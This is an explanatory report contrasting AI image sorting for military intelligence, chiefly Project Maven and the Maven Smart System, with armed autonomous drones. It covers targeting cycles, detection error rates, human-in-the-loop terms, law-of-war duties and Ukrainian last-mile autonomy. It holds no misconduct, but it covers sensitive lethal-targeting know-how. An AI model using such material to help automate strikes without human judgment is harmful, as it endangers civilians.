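# Why AI image sorting for military intelligence is treated differently from armed autonomous drones

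## What separates an image-sorting tool from an autonomous weapon?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and label objects in video and photographs from drones, aircraft and satellites, so that intelligence staff do not have to search it all by eye. The best-known example of this image sorting is Project Maven, a US military programme. Armed forces also field autonomous weapons, often drones, which can select and strike a target without further human intervention. Both can rely on the same kind of image-recognition model, but they differ in what happens after the model labels an object. Governments, diplomats and technology companies restrict autonomous weapons far more than image sorting, mainly because image sorting is supposed to leave the decision to attack to a person.

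### One truck, two drones

Suppose an unarmed surveillance drone films a truck on a country road. Its video goes to a ground station, where a detector (an image-recognition model that marks and labels objects in a picture or video) draws a box around the truck and labels it "military truck". An analyst compares the detection with earlier footage or other intelligence, then either discards it or puts the truck forward as a possible target, a step called target nomination. A commander considers whether the truck is a lawful target, who else is on the road and which weapon would suit, then approves or refuses the attack. If the commander approves, a weapon crew, perhaps many kilometres away, finds the truck again and fires. Armies divide these jobs in different ways, but in this arrangement the label cannot lead to an attack unless the analyst, the commander and the crew each choose to act.

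An armed autonomous drone carries the camera, the detector and a warhead on a single aircraft. Before launch, its operators load a target profile, a description of what the drone may attack in terms its sensors can register, and limit the area and length of the flight. Once the drone reaches the area, the detector labels a truck, the software matches the label to the profile, and the drone dives at it. The operators decided what type of truck the drone could attack, but nobody looked at this particular truck before the drone attacked it.

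An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made in advance, and its software selects the specific target during the attack. With decision support, a person interprets the software's output and makes the specific decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) draw roughly this distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

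Armed autonomous drones exist. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. A loitering munition is a drone that can wait over an area for a target and destroys itself in the strike. Ukrainian intelligence calls the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to select and engage targets even where jamming has cut the radio link. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could already find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself.

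A mistake also leads to harm differently with each drone. Suppose both drones wrongly label a farmer's truck a "military truck". The armed drone will attack the farmer unless something prevents it. The surveillance drone's error does harm only if people accept the label and act on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore locate the safeguards in different places. For autonomous weapons, they list limits built in before launch, such as target types and geographical range, and ways to intervene afterwards, such as a kill switch. For decision support, they focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

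Militaries also want the two for different reasons. An autonomous weapon lets a force reach farther, stay in an area longer and act faster, and it can keep working where communications fail or where commanders would rather not send people. Militaries want image sorting because their sensors collect more data than analysts can interpret.

### The targeting cycle

Military planners call the sequence of steps around a strike the targeting cycle. It starts before anyone films a truck on a road, when a headquarters decides what it is trying to achieve, and continues after the strike, when somebody has to find out whether it worked. Doctrines divide the cycle differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones, including those of NATO and the US Air Force, into four phases.

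1. Commanders set the overall goals, for instance to stop supplies from reaching one stretch of the front.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces execute the mission: they locate the target and attack it.
4. Staff assess the effect.

Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, the mission itself, where they identify, select and use force against targets. Decision-support systems can contribute to all four phases. Their use in the first, setting goals, is still mostly an aspiration, apart from the indirect influence of computer-aided wargames. In the second phase, armed forces reportedly already use such software to nominate and rank targets. One method compares a person's daily movements and habits with those of people already under suspicion. An American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose a munition for a given target.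 Some commentators think software could also help protect civilians in this phase by mapping critical infrastructure, which would improve estimates of the damage an attack would do to them. During the mission, the software can track a moving target or show which weapons are available, and afterwards it can help staff assess the damage.

In practice the phases overlap and run backwards. If the truck was on nobody's list when the surveillance drone took off, it may be identified, approved as a target and attacked within one flight. Force occurs in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. Part of that decision may even date from development, when engineers chose which types of object the system would recognise.

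A finer breakdown, common in the US Air Force, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) recommends asking which of these steps a machine performs by itself, since a system may be autonomous in one step and not in another. The "find" step alone includes collecting data, assessing it, and flagging an object as hostile. Lundgren and Wood are much less troubled by software that tracks a truck a person has already identified than by software that finds the truck and leaves a person to track it.

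### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision and the action to them. The detector gives information when it labels the truck. A prediction might estimate where the truck will be in an hour, and a recommendation might nominate the truck as a target or propose a way to attack it. One product can do all three or only some of them.

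*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Machine learning replaced much of that work with training on large amounts of data, which made it practical to recognise tanks or aircraft in live video.

Wood and colleagues also distinguish intelligence processing from target nomination, although the same company may sell both and the same screen may show both. Their example of intelligence processing is MetaConstellation, from the US software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and its image-recognition models detect and follow objects such as vehicles and buildings. Palantir says users can write rules that trigger automatic alerts. Such an alert might report that a truck has arrived at a depot. It would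 become target nomination if it also recommended attacking the truck, because the person reading it would then have to consider whether to attack.

Much military decision support has nothing to do with targeting. Armed forces use it, or plan to, for supply, maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargaming. Wood and colleagues also list doctrine development and office work. Image sorting itself can be used to report how many aircraft are at an airfield, with no strike in mind.

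### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system roughly as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Because the definition is based on what a weapon can do, it includes one that an operator watches and can override, if the weapon would carry on without the operator's input.

The definition does not mention AI, and a weapon can meet it without using any. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons because a landmine detonates under whoever steps on it, with nobody choosing the victim. "Autonomous" does not imply a will or a capacity for moral choice. Lundgren and Wood prefer to say that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. Saying that a drone "decides" to strike is shorthand for saying that a sensor reading meets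 a condition somebody set.

States and scholars dispute the definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood call the broad definition the "standard view" and find it in the positions of the United States, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. It covers missile-defence batteries and radar-seeking missiles that have been in service for decades. Read loosely, they argue, it might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda. Other, "demanding" views require something closer to understanding. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened that wording. A government can therefore change whether its weapons count as autonomous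 by changing its definition, which is one reason diplomats argue so hard over the text.

Those arguments continue at the United Nations. *Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by an expert group there called the CCW GGE on LAWS, would treat a weapon as autonomous even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, as the armed drone's operators did before launch. A conference in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and the group will continue drafting in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

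A semi-autonomous weapon system falls between the two drones. Once activated, it is meant to engage only targets that a person has selected. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, allows such a weapon to search for possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. "Fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch, count as semi-autonomous if the crew has picked the target and follows procedures that make it likely the missile will find only that target. An operator would mark the truck on a screen and the drone would do the rest, even if the radio link then failed, so this strike and the autonomous one could look identical from the road.

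### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms, based on a person's role in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only after a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can complete the whole sequence by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises, or nobody could intervene in time. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

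*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision of the US directive on autonomous weapons, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy. The directive instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also defines an operator as a person, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) observes, so the judgment it reserves to the operator is a person's.

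The loop terms also describe how a force uses a weapon at a given moment, which can change while the hardware stays the same. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator must order the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target on its own. By some accounts, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can complete a mission alone, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from cases like the Patriot that a system's configuration, rules of engagement and place under command can determine what it is more than its intrinsic properties do.

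"In the loop" describes only a person's position in the sequence. The term applies both to an operator with ten seconds and one blurred frame and to a commander with a day and a thick file.

### Three duties in the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to the attack on the truck whichever drone is involved. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out three duties that bear directly on the choice of a target.

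Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, which includes warning civilians where circumstances permit.

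A detector's label helps mainly with distinction, such as telling a military truck from a farmer's. Judging proportionality requires facts the label does not contain, such as who is walking beside the truck and how much its cargo matters to the battle that day. Precautions may mean filming for another ten minutes, choosing a smaller warhead, or waiting until the truck has left the village.

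## How does Project Maven sort images, and what has it become?

Project Maven began in 2017 as a small Pentagon team building software to scan drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The platform that grew out of it, the Maven Smart System, still labels images, but its users can now also nominate a target, choose a weapon for it and order the strike on the same screen.

### More video than anyone could watch

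In the 2010s the United States fought al-Qaeda and Islamic State (ISIS) with few troops on the ground and a growing fleet of drones. The Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, by the political scientist Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, estimates that American drones sent back about 327,000 hours of video in 2011. In 2017 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, may have collected about 700,000 hours on its own, or eighty years of continuous viewing. In 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from small drones in Baghdad and asked who was analysing it, but nobody was.

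Analysts who did watch the video spent much of their time counting. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described people counting cars on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who directed Maven, ruled out hiring another 1,000 analysts as unrealistic.

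Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded the project on 26 April 2017 in a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, he had already seen a demonstration of a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. A start-up had trained it on unclassified drone video for $120,000. The team's aim was to turn the department's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Its first task was to "augment or automate" the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against ISIS, beginning with "object detection, classification, and alerts".

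The Pentagon deliberately kept this first task narrow. According to Allen, outside experts had advised it to start with a problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran Maven day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes him as saying in July 2017 that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon". A year later, according to C4ISRNet's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative*, officials were still describing software that made a first pass through the footage and highlighted details for a person to review and act on.

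Cukor's "any time soon" was a forecast, though, and Work's memo does not mention targeting or reserve any decision for a person. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Work later said to her that he had always wanted AI for the sake of autonomy, meaning both software that pairs targets with weapons and machines that move by themselves. Part of this plan was public from the start. In December 2017, Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* reported that the team hoped to run its algorithms on the drones themselves one day, partly in case a drone lost contact with its base.

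### From a training image to a box on the screen

Software learns to recognise a truck from many labelled images of trucks. Maven started with 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against ISIS. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, Allen reports, and the team wanted a million by the end of January. It needed that many because a truck looks different from another height or angle, in a crowd, or through a worse camera. Collecting the footage was slow too. Engineers posted hard drives to units abroad, asked them to copy their best video, and had the drives shipped to Florida for sorting and labelling. Fifty or more drives were in transit at any time, according to the Modern War Institute.

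During training, the model predicts what each picture contains and where in the picture it is. A program compares these predictions with human labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model can label pictures that no person has labelled.

The detector examines the video one still frame at a time. A typical detector gives each box and label a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 for a truck means an 80% chance that the object is a truck only if somebody has checked the scores against correct labels and adjusted them. People choose a threshold, and the software displays only the boxes that score above it. A lower threshold catches more real trucks but also lets through more mistakes.

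Working frame by frame also caused one of Maven's first practical problems. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's early detections flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in another. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a truck scores 0.55 in one frame and 0.45 in the next, its box appears and then vanishes. The boxes distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software.

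A tracker reduces the flicker by comparing the boxes in successive frames and treating those that overlap and look alike as one object. It can keep following a truck through a few frames in which the detector missed it. To place objects on a map, Maven's team passed its detections to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that worked out their coordinates. In general, software can calculate an object's position from the drone's location, the direction of its camera and the height of the ground. Shanahan said analysts had previously worked out coordinates by hand.

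All these steps are still image sorting, since the software reports only that something resembling a truck is at certain coordinates. But an attacker needs the same coordinates as an analyst.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 vehicles on a district's roads, 20 of which are military. It flags 90% of the military vehicles, which is 18, and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,980 civilian vehicles, or about 100. An analyst therefore receives about 118 flags, and only 18 of them, or about 15%, are right.

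The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (military vehicles × detection rate) ÷ (military vehicles × detection rate + civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate)

A lower false-alarm rate changes the result a great deal, and so does a different place:

| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military vehicles, 1% false alarms | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
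| 20 military vehicles, 0.1% false alarms | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 2,000 military vehicles, 1% false alarms | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

The last row describes the original detector near a front line, where a fifth of the 10,000 vehicles are military. Nearly all the vehicles it flags are now military, even though the software hasn't changed. A test against an army's columns is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector would perform when searching for a few insurgents among thousands of civilians, which was Maven's first job.

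Accuracy can hide this problem. In the first row, the detector classifies about 99% of all vehicles correctly because it does not flag almost 9,900 civilian ones. A detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate still, at 99.8%.

Raising the confidence threshold usually reduces false flags but increases misses. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%, the analyst would get 14 correct flags and about 10 false ones, and the system would miss six military vehicles.

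A list of 118 vehicles is a great help to an analyst who would otherwise have to look at 10,000, even if most of the list is wrong. But if a weapon attacked everything on the list, about five in six of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian.

### From a flag to a strike order

A second source of information can remove many false flags. If analysts check all 118 flags against radar data or intercepted radio signals, and the check keeps 90% of the flags on military vehicles and 10% of those on civilian ones, about 16 correct flags and 10 false ones remain. The share that is right rises to about 62%. This assumes that the two sources produce different mistakes, but a civilian lorry of the same model as an army lorry might look military in both the images and the radar data.

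The Maven Smart System combines many such sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) cites Manson's reporting that Central Command's version took in 179 data sources in 2024. These can include drone video, several types of radar, intercepted signals and documents, and the system shows them all on one map. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Combining sources goes beyond sorting images, but the software still only gives people information.

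The platform shows a detection as a yellow box on the screen, and a person is responsible for checking the label. Manson described an early choice between a box, which leaves the object visible, and a blob, which might cover the weapon on somebody's shoulder. Users may not always check carefully. One officer told her of agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Next, the user can select a detected object as a possible target. The person makes the nomination if the screen shows every vehicle in the area and they pick one, but the software makes it if it presents a short list of likely targets for the person to review. Either way, the platform is now doing more than sorting images. Special operations troops had asked for something like this when they first tried Maven. They wanted to click on a dot and turn the object under it into a numbered target.

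An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result through surveillance feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

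In this sequence, a commander still makes the final decision to strike, but people do less of the work leading up to it. Manson found that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of those points, with a person supervising at one.

### From video labels to the Maven Smart System

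Maven's first algorithms reached the field in December 2017, and they only sorted images. Government Executive reported that they were working on video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that Manson also traces a deployment that month to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia. The team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

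Accounts of the first months conflict. Allen, writing that same December, reported strong praise from users. Kraus, following Manson, says that operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. The Modern War Institute article reports that the first special operations teams saw potential in the tools but were unimpressed by their performance. These later accounts are more convincing, particularly the Modern War Institute article, which the head of the command that tried the tools co-wrote. A Maven contractor eventually persuaded the operators in Somalia to try again, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

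By the end of 2018 more than 60 sites were using Maven. Its algorithms were still sorting material, which had grown to include text, photographs, security camera feeds and footage from balloons.

Its contractors changed at about the same time. Google, which had supplied algorithms, let its contract lapse in 2019 after employees protested. Another company maintained those algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Cukor had asked Palantir for a single display of all the intelligence, and Manson says the company also hoped to do the data analysis. Palantir's prototype beat several others and became the Maven Smart System. Until then, most users had seen Maven's boxes inside whatever program they already used to watch drone video. "Maven" remains the name of the wider programme, which includes the detectors, and the Smart System is the platform that displays their results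 alongside other intelligence.

Maven began to do more than sort images in 2020, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing whether the platform could help directly with targeting. Maven also began training models on satellite photographs that year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", each usually with an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The name avoided any suggestion that Americans were fighting Russia, but Ukraine might strike these places, so sending them amounted to nominating targets.

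Maven later added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let users question the system in ordinary language. A former Maven technologist told Manson that these models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. Suggesting courses of action is a form of recommendation, even when the system starts from images. The platform first relied on Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon was preparing to remove from classified work by October 2026, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

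Two further developments reduce the human role in sorting. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's image-recognition models in 2022. Frank Whitworth, who led the agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, and that "no human hands" would take part in producing or sending that type of report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A commander could then receive a detection that no analyst had checked. In a recent US Army exercise, the arms maker Northrop Grumman demonstrated a drone called Lumberjack that detected targets autonomously through the Maven Smart System, according to DefenseScoop. The demonstration linked Maven's software directly to a drone, though detecting a target is not the same as attacking it.

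### Users, contracts and control in late 2026

A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to bring the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 the platform had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, a senior Pentagon official said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The figures from between those dates don't quite agree. Stanley still spoke of "over 50 thousand users" in May, while CSIS had extrapolated roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

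Much of this use doesn't involve images. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven also handles logistics, supply chains and budgeting, and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is an approved purchase with its own place in the defence budget, which would give the platform what Feinberg called "stable funding and resourcing", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). According to ArcaMax, his memo put the Army in charge of all Maven contracts and moved oversight of the platform to the Chief Digital and AI Office. In August that office had a new Maven director and a plan to make the platform central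 to command and control, although some sources questioned its early effects, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). By late November the office had become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. Experts were asking it to publish as much about its work as it had under its old name, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

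The Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025. For fiscal 2027 it has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to the platform, according to *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026). Maven's own budget is classified, so outsiders cannot easily work out the total cost.

Allies are buying the platform too. NATO acquired a version in 2025. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years' access. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a rollout across the Polish forces.

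### Published accuracy and speed

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are nine years old and come from a trial in the Middle East in December 2017. A few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. After little more than a week and six updates, it was right around 80% of the time. The test used live ScanEagle video, which showed more scrub and fewer buildings than the training footage, as well as unfamiliar animals. Part of the improvement probably came from adapting the software to that one place, so that part might not have carried over to other places.

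Other accounts of the same period report worse results. The Modern War Institute article puts early accuracy at around 50%, with many false detections and difficulty telling men, women and children apart. Kraus reports that Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. These figures and the 80% figure can both be correct, because a detector can recognise most of the real trucks in a video even if most of the things it labels as trucks are something else. None of these accounts specifies exactly what the percentages counted.

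Newer official statements focus on speed. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that AI can sift large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone and "often more accurately", but he gave no accuracy rate. He said that Maven and a second data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in the war with Iran, and that Central Command now needed hours instead of weeks to synchronise its targeting. He did not say which steps the shorter timeline covered or how much of it went to human review.

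In an earlier comparison with clearer conditions, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used the platform in exercises in 2023 and 2024 and matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This suggests that the platform saves a great deal of labour, though exercises are much less confusing than war.

CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before the platform existed. Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson, who has reported on the platform's use in that war, cautioned that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and munitions a force has ready, and it does not show how many of the targets were correct. CSIS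 says the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate.

Feinberg wrote in his memo that program-of-record status would bring rigorous standards for testing and evaluation. According to Tom's Hardware, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, reported the same month that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office.

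## What changes when image recognition is built into an armed drone?

The recognition software may change very little. Much of the visual AI on Ukrainian drones relies on free, open-source detectors such as YOLOv8, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, and anyone can download the same models to count cars in a car park. Wood and colleagues point out that software for sorting intelligence and software for nominating targets can make the same mistakes, equally severe, but that a mistake matters more once it becomes a target nomination. The same holds for weapons. The harm a wrong detection can do depends on where the software sends it and on who has to act before anyone uses force.

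A detector on a drone tends to work in worse conditions than an analyst's software. The analyst's software can run in a data centre, while a drone that has lost its radio link has only its onboard computer. More computing power adds weight and uses more electricity, which leaves less capacity for range, sensors or explosives, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Cheap cameras also make detection harder, because a detector often misses a target that covers only a few pixels. One Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot.

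### A scale of arrangements

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers generally treat autonomy as a spectrum rather than something a weapon either has or lacks. Six arrangements cover the range from a labelled picture to a drone that finds its own targets.

| Arrangement | What the software does | When a person last judges this particular target |
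|---|---|---|
| Labels for an analyst | Marks objects on a screen | At each stage: nomination, approval and firing |
| Ranked target list | Proposes targets and puts them in order | On approving the target, and again at firing if the crew can see it |
| Cue for a weapon crew | Points out an object for a person to fire at | At the moment of firing |
| Last-mile autonomy | Follows and hits an object that a person has picked | On picking it, shortly before impact or much earlier |
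| Veto only | Selects a target and attacks unless a person stops it | In the time before the attack, if the person looks |
| Search and attack | Searches an area and attacks whatever fits a stored description | Never |

Up to and including last-mile autonomy, the drone doesn't attack the truck until a person has picked it out. If the operator is distracted or jamming cuts the link before then, the truck survives. If the operator has only a veto, the drone attacks unless somebody intervenes, so a distracted operator or a broken link lets the attack go ahead. When a drone searches and attacks by itself, its operators have chosen only a type of target and a place, and at launch they may not know whether any such target is there.

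The earlier arrangements also shape what people decide. Blanchard and Bruun note that a ranked list influences which possible targets its users see and concentrate on. A truck near the top therefore gets attention that another truck might have deserved more. A cue can also direct a person to something they would have missed. Martyshchenko, reporting for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, quoted praise for software that puts a square around a target a kilometre away that the user may not see. The user still has to fire, but may have little besides the square to go on, and people don't always check such prompts carefully.

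### Last-mile autonomy

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the camera feed. Jamming can cut the feed or the controls just before impact. With last-mile autonomy, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works, and the drone then follows that object and flies into it even if the link fails.

A New York Times account from December 2025, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes one such attack. Russian jammers had defeated earlier attempts, so a Ukrainian crew tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. One of its cameras focused on a building in Borysivka. A soldier known as Bober checked the imagery and a digital map and agreed that this was the target. The pilot, Lipa, said "Locked in" and flipped a switch, and the drone descended without further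 guidance, losing its signal on the way. Two people had judged that particular building before software took over the final approach.

The simplest tracking software on an armed drone needs no image recognition. Kyiv Independent compares it to the focus tracking on an ordinary camera, which follows a patch of the picture without classifying what is in it. Such a tracker can lose a truck that drives into shadow or behind trees. Newer software recognises the truck as a truck and can find it again when it reappears. This makes the drone more reliable, but it also means that a recognition error can affect the attack, since the software could lock onto a different truck beyond the trees.

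The time between a person's choice of target and the impact matters as much as the software. Litnarovych, writing for United24 Media in 2026, reports that Ukrainian drones use machine vision in the last several hundred metres. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, 300 metres takes about 11 seconds. But the American company Shield AI and Ukraine's Iron Belly have tested a much longer gap. In their trial, a V-BAT surveillance drone photographed a practice target, a civilian car, from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered and reached the car without its operators touching the controls.

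The Kyiv Independent estimates that this method could extend the "last mile" to 100 kilometres or more, which at the same assumed speed is an hour's flight. A judgment about who is near a target goes out of date much faster than one about what the target is. The person would still have chosen the car, and the drone might still find the right one, but within that hour the owner could park it outside a school.

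Wood and colleagues use "last mile" more broadly, to include both weapons that make the final choice of target within tight limits and drones that become autonomous only when the link fails. Ukraine has said that drones that attacked Russian aircraft in June 2025 had this fallback autonomy, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find and strike targets after losing signal*. That counts as last-mile autonomy in the narrower sense only if a pilot had already picked out each aircraft.

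Published hit rates usually measure how often a drone reaches the object it was aiming at, not whether that object was the right target. If a pilot mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck and the drone strikes it, the strike still counts as a hit. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that manually flown drones were hitting only 30–50% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the drone-software company The Fourth Law, told Kyiv Independent that his products had raised one brigade's rate from 20% to 80%, though this figure is preliminary and comes from the seller. DroneXL (2026) puts the rate for Schmidt's drones above 70%.

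### Weapons that select the target

The Patriot air-defence system detects and tracks incoming aircraft and missiles whether its crew has chosen manual or auto-fire mode. The crew must approve each launch in manual mode, while in auto-fire mode the system launches unless the crew intervenes. The crew can try to stop a mistaken launch, but against a fast missile it may have only seconds to notice the mistake.

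Loitering munitions vary more widely in autonomy. Primitive versions date from the 1960s, according to Fortune (2022), long before modern image recognition. Because they can wait, a crew can launch one before finding a target, then either choose the target through the drone's camera or leave the choice to the munition, as with Israel's Harpy. A weapon described as a loitering munition may therefore be autonomous or not.

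Some missiles occupy a middle position. The American LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile, can pick out a specific ship from a group. A commander who fires it may have judged the group, its position and its likely nationality without choosing which ship it will hit. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to stationary targets by itself in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these images would make about four to nine hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill the people inside the vehicles it hits.

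When drones work in groups, it is harder to tell whether a person or the software chooses the target. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Ukraine starts using AI-powered drone swarms to attack Russian positions, WSJ says* (2025) describes a common operation with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. An operator gives them a zone in which to look for an enemy trench, and "the command to engage when it is spotted". The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the drones work out between them when to release the bombs and which of them will do it. The quoted phrase could mean that the operator sees the trench and then gives the command, in which case a person has chosen the target and the software handles the details. It could also mean that the operator gives the command in advance and the drones select the trench themselves.

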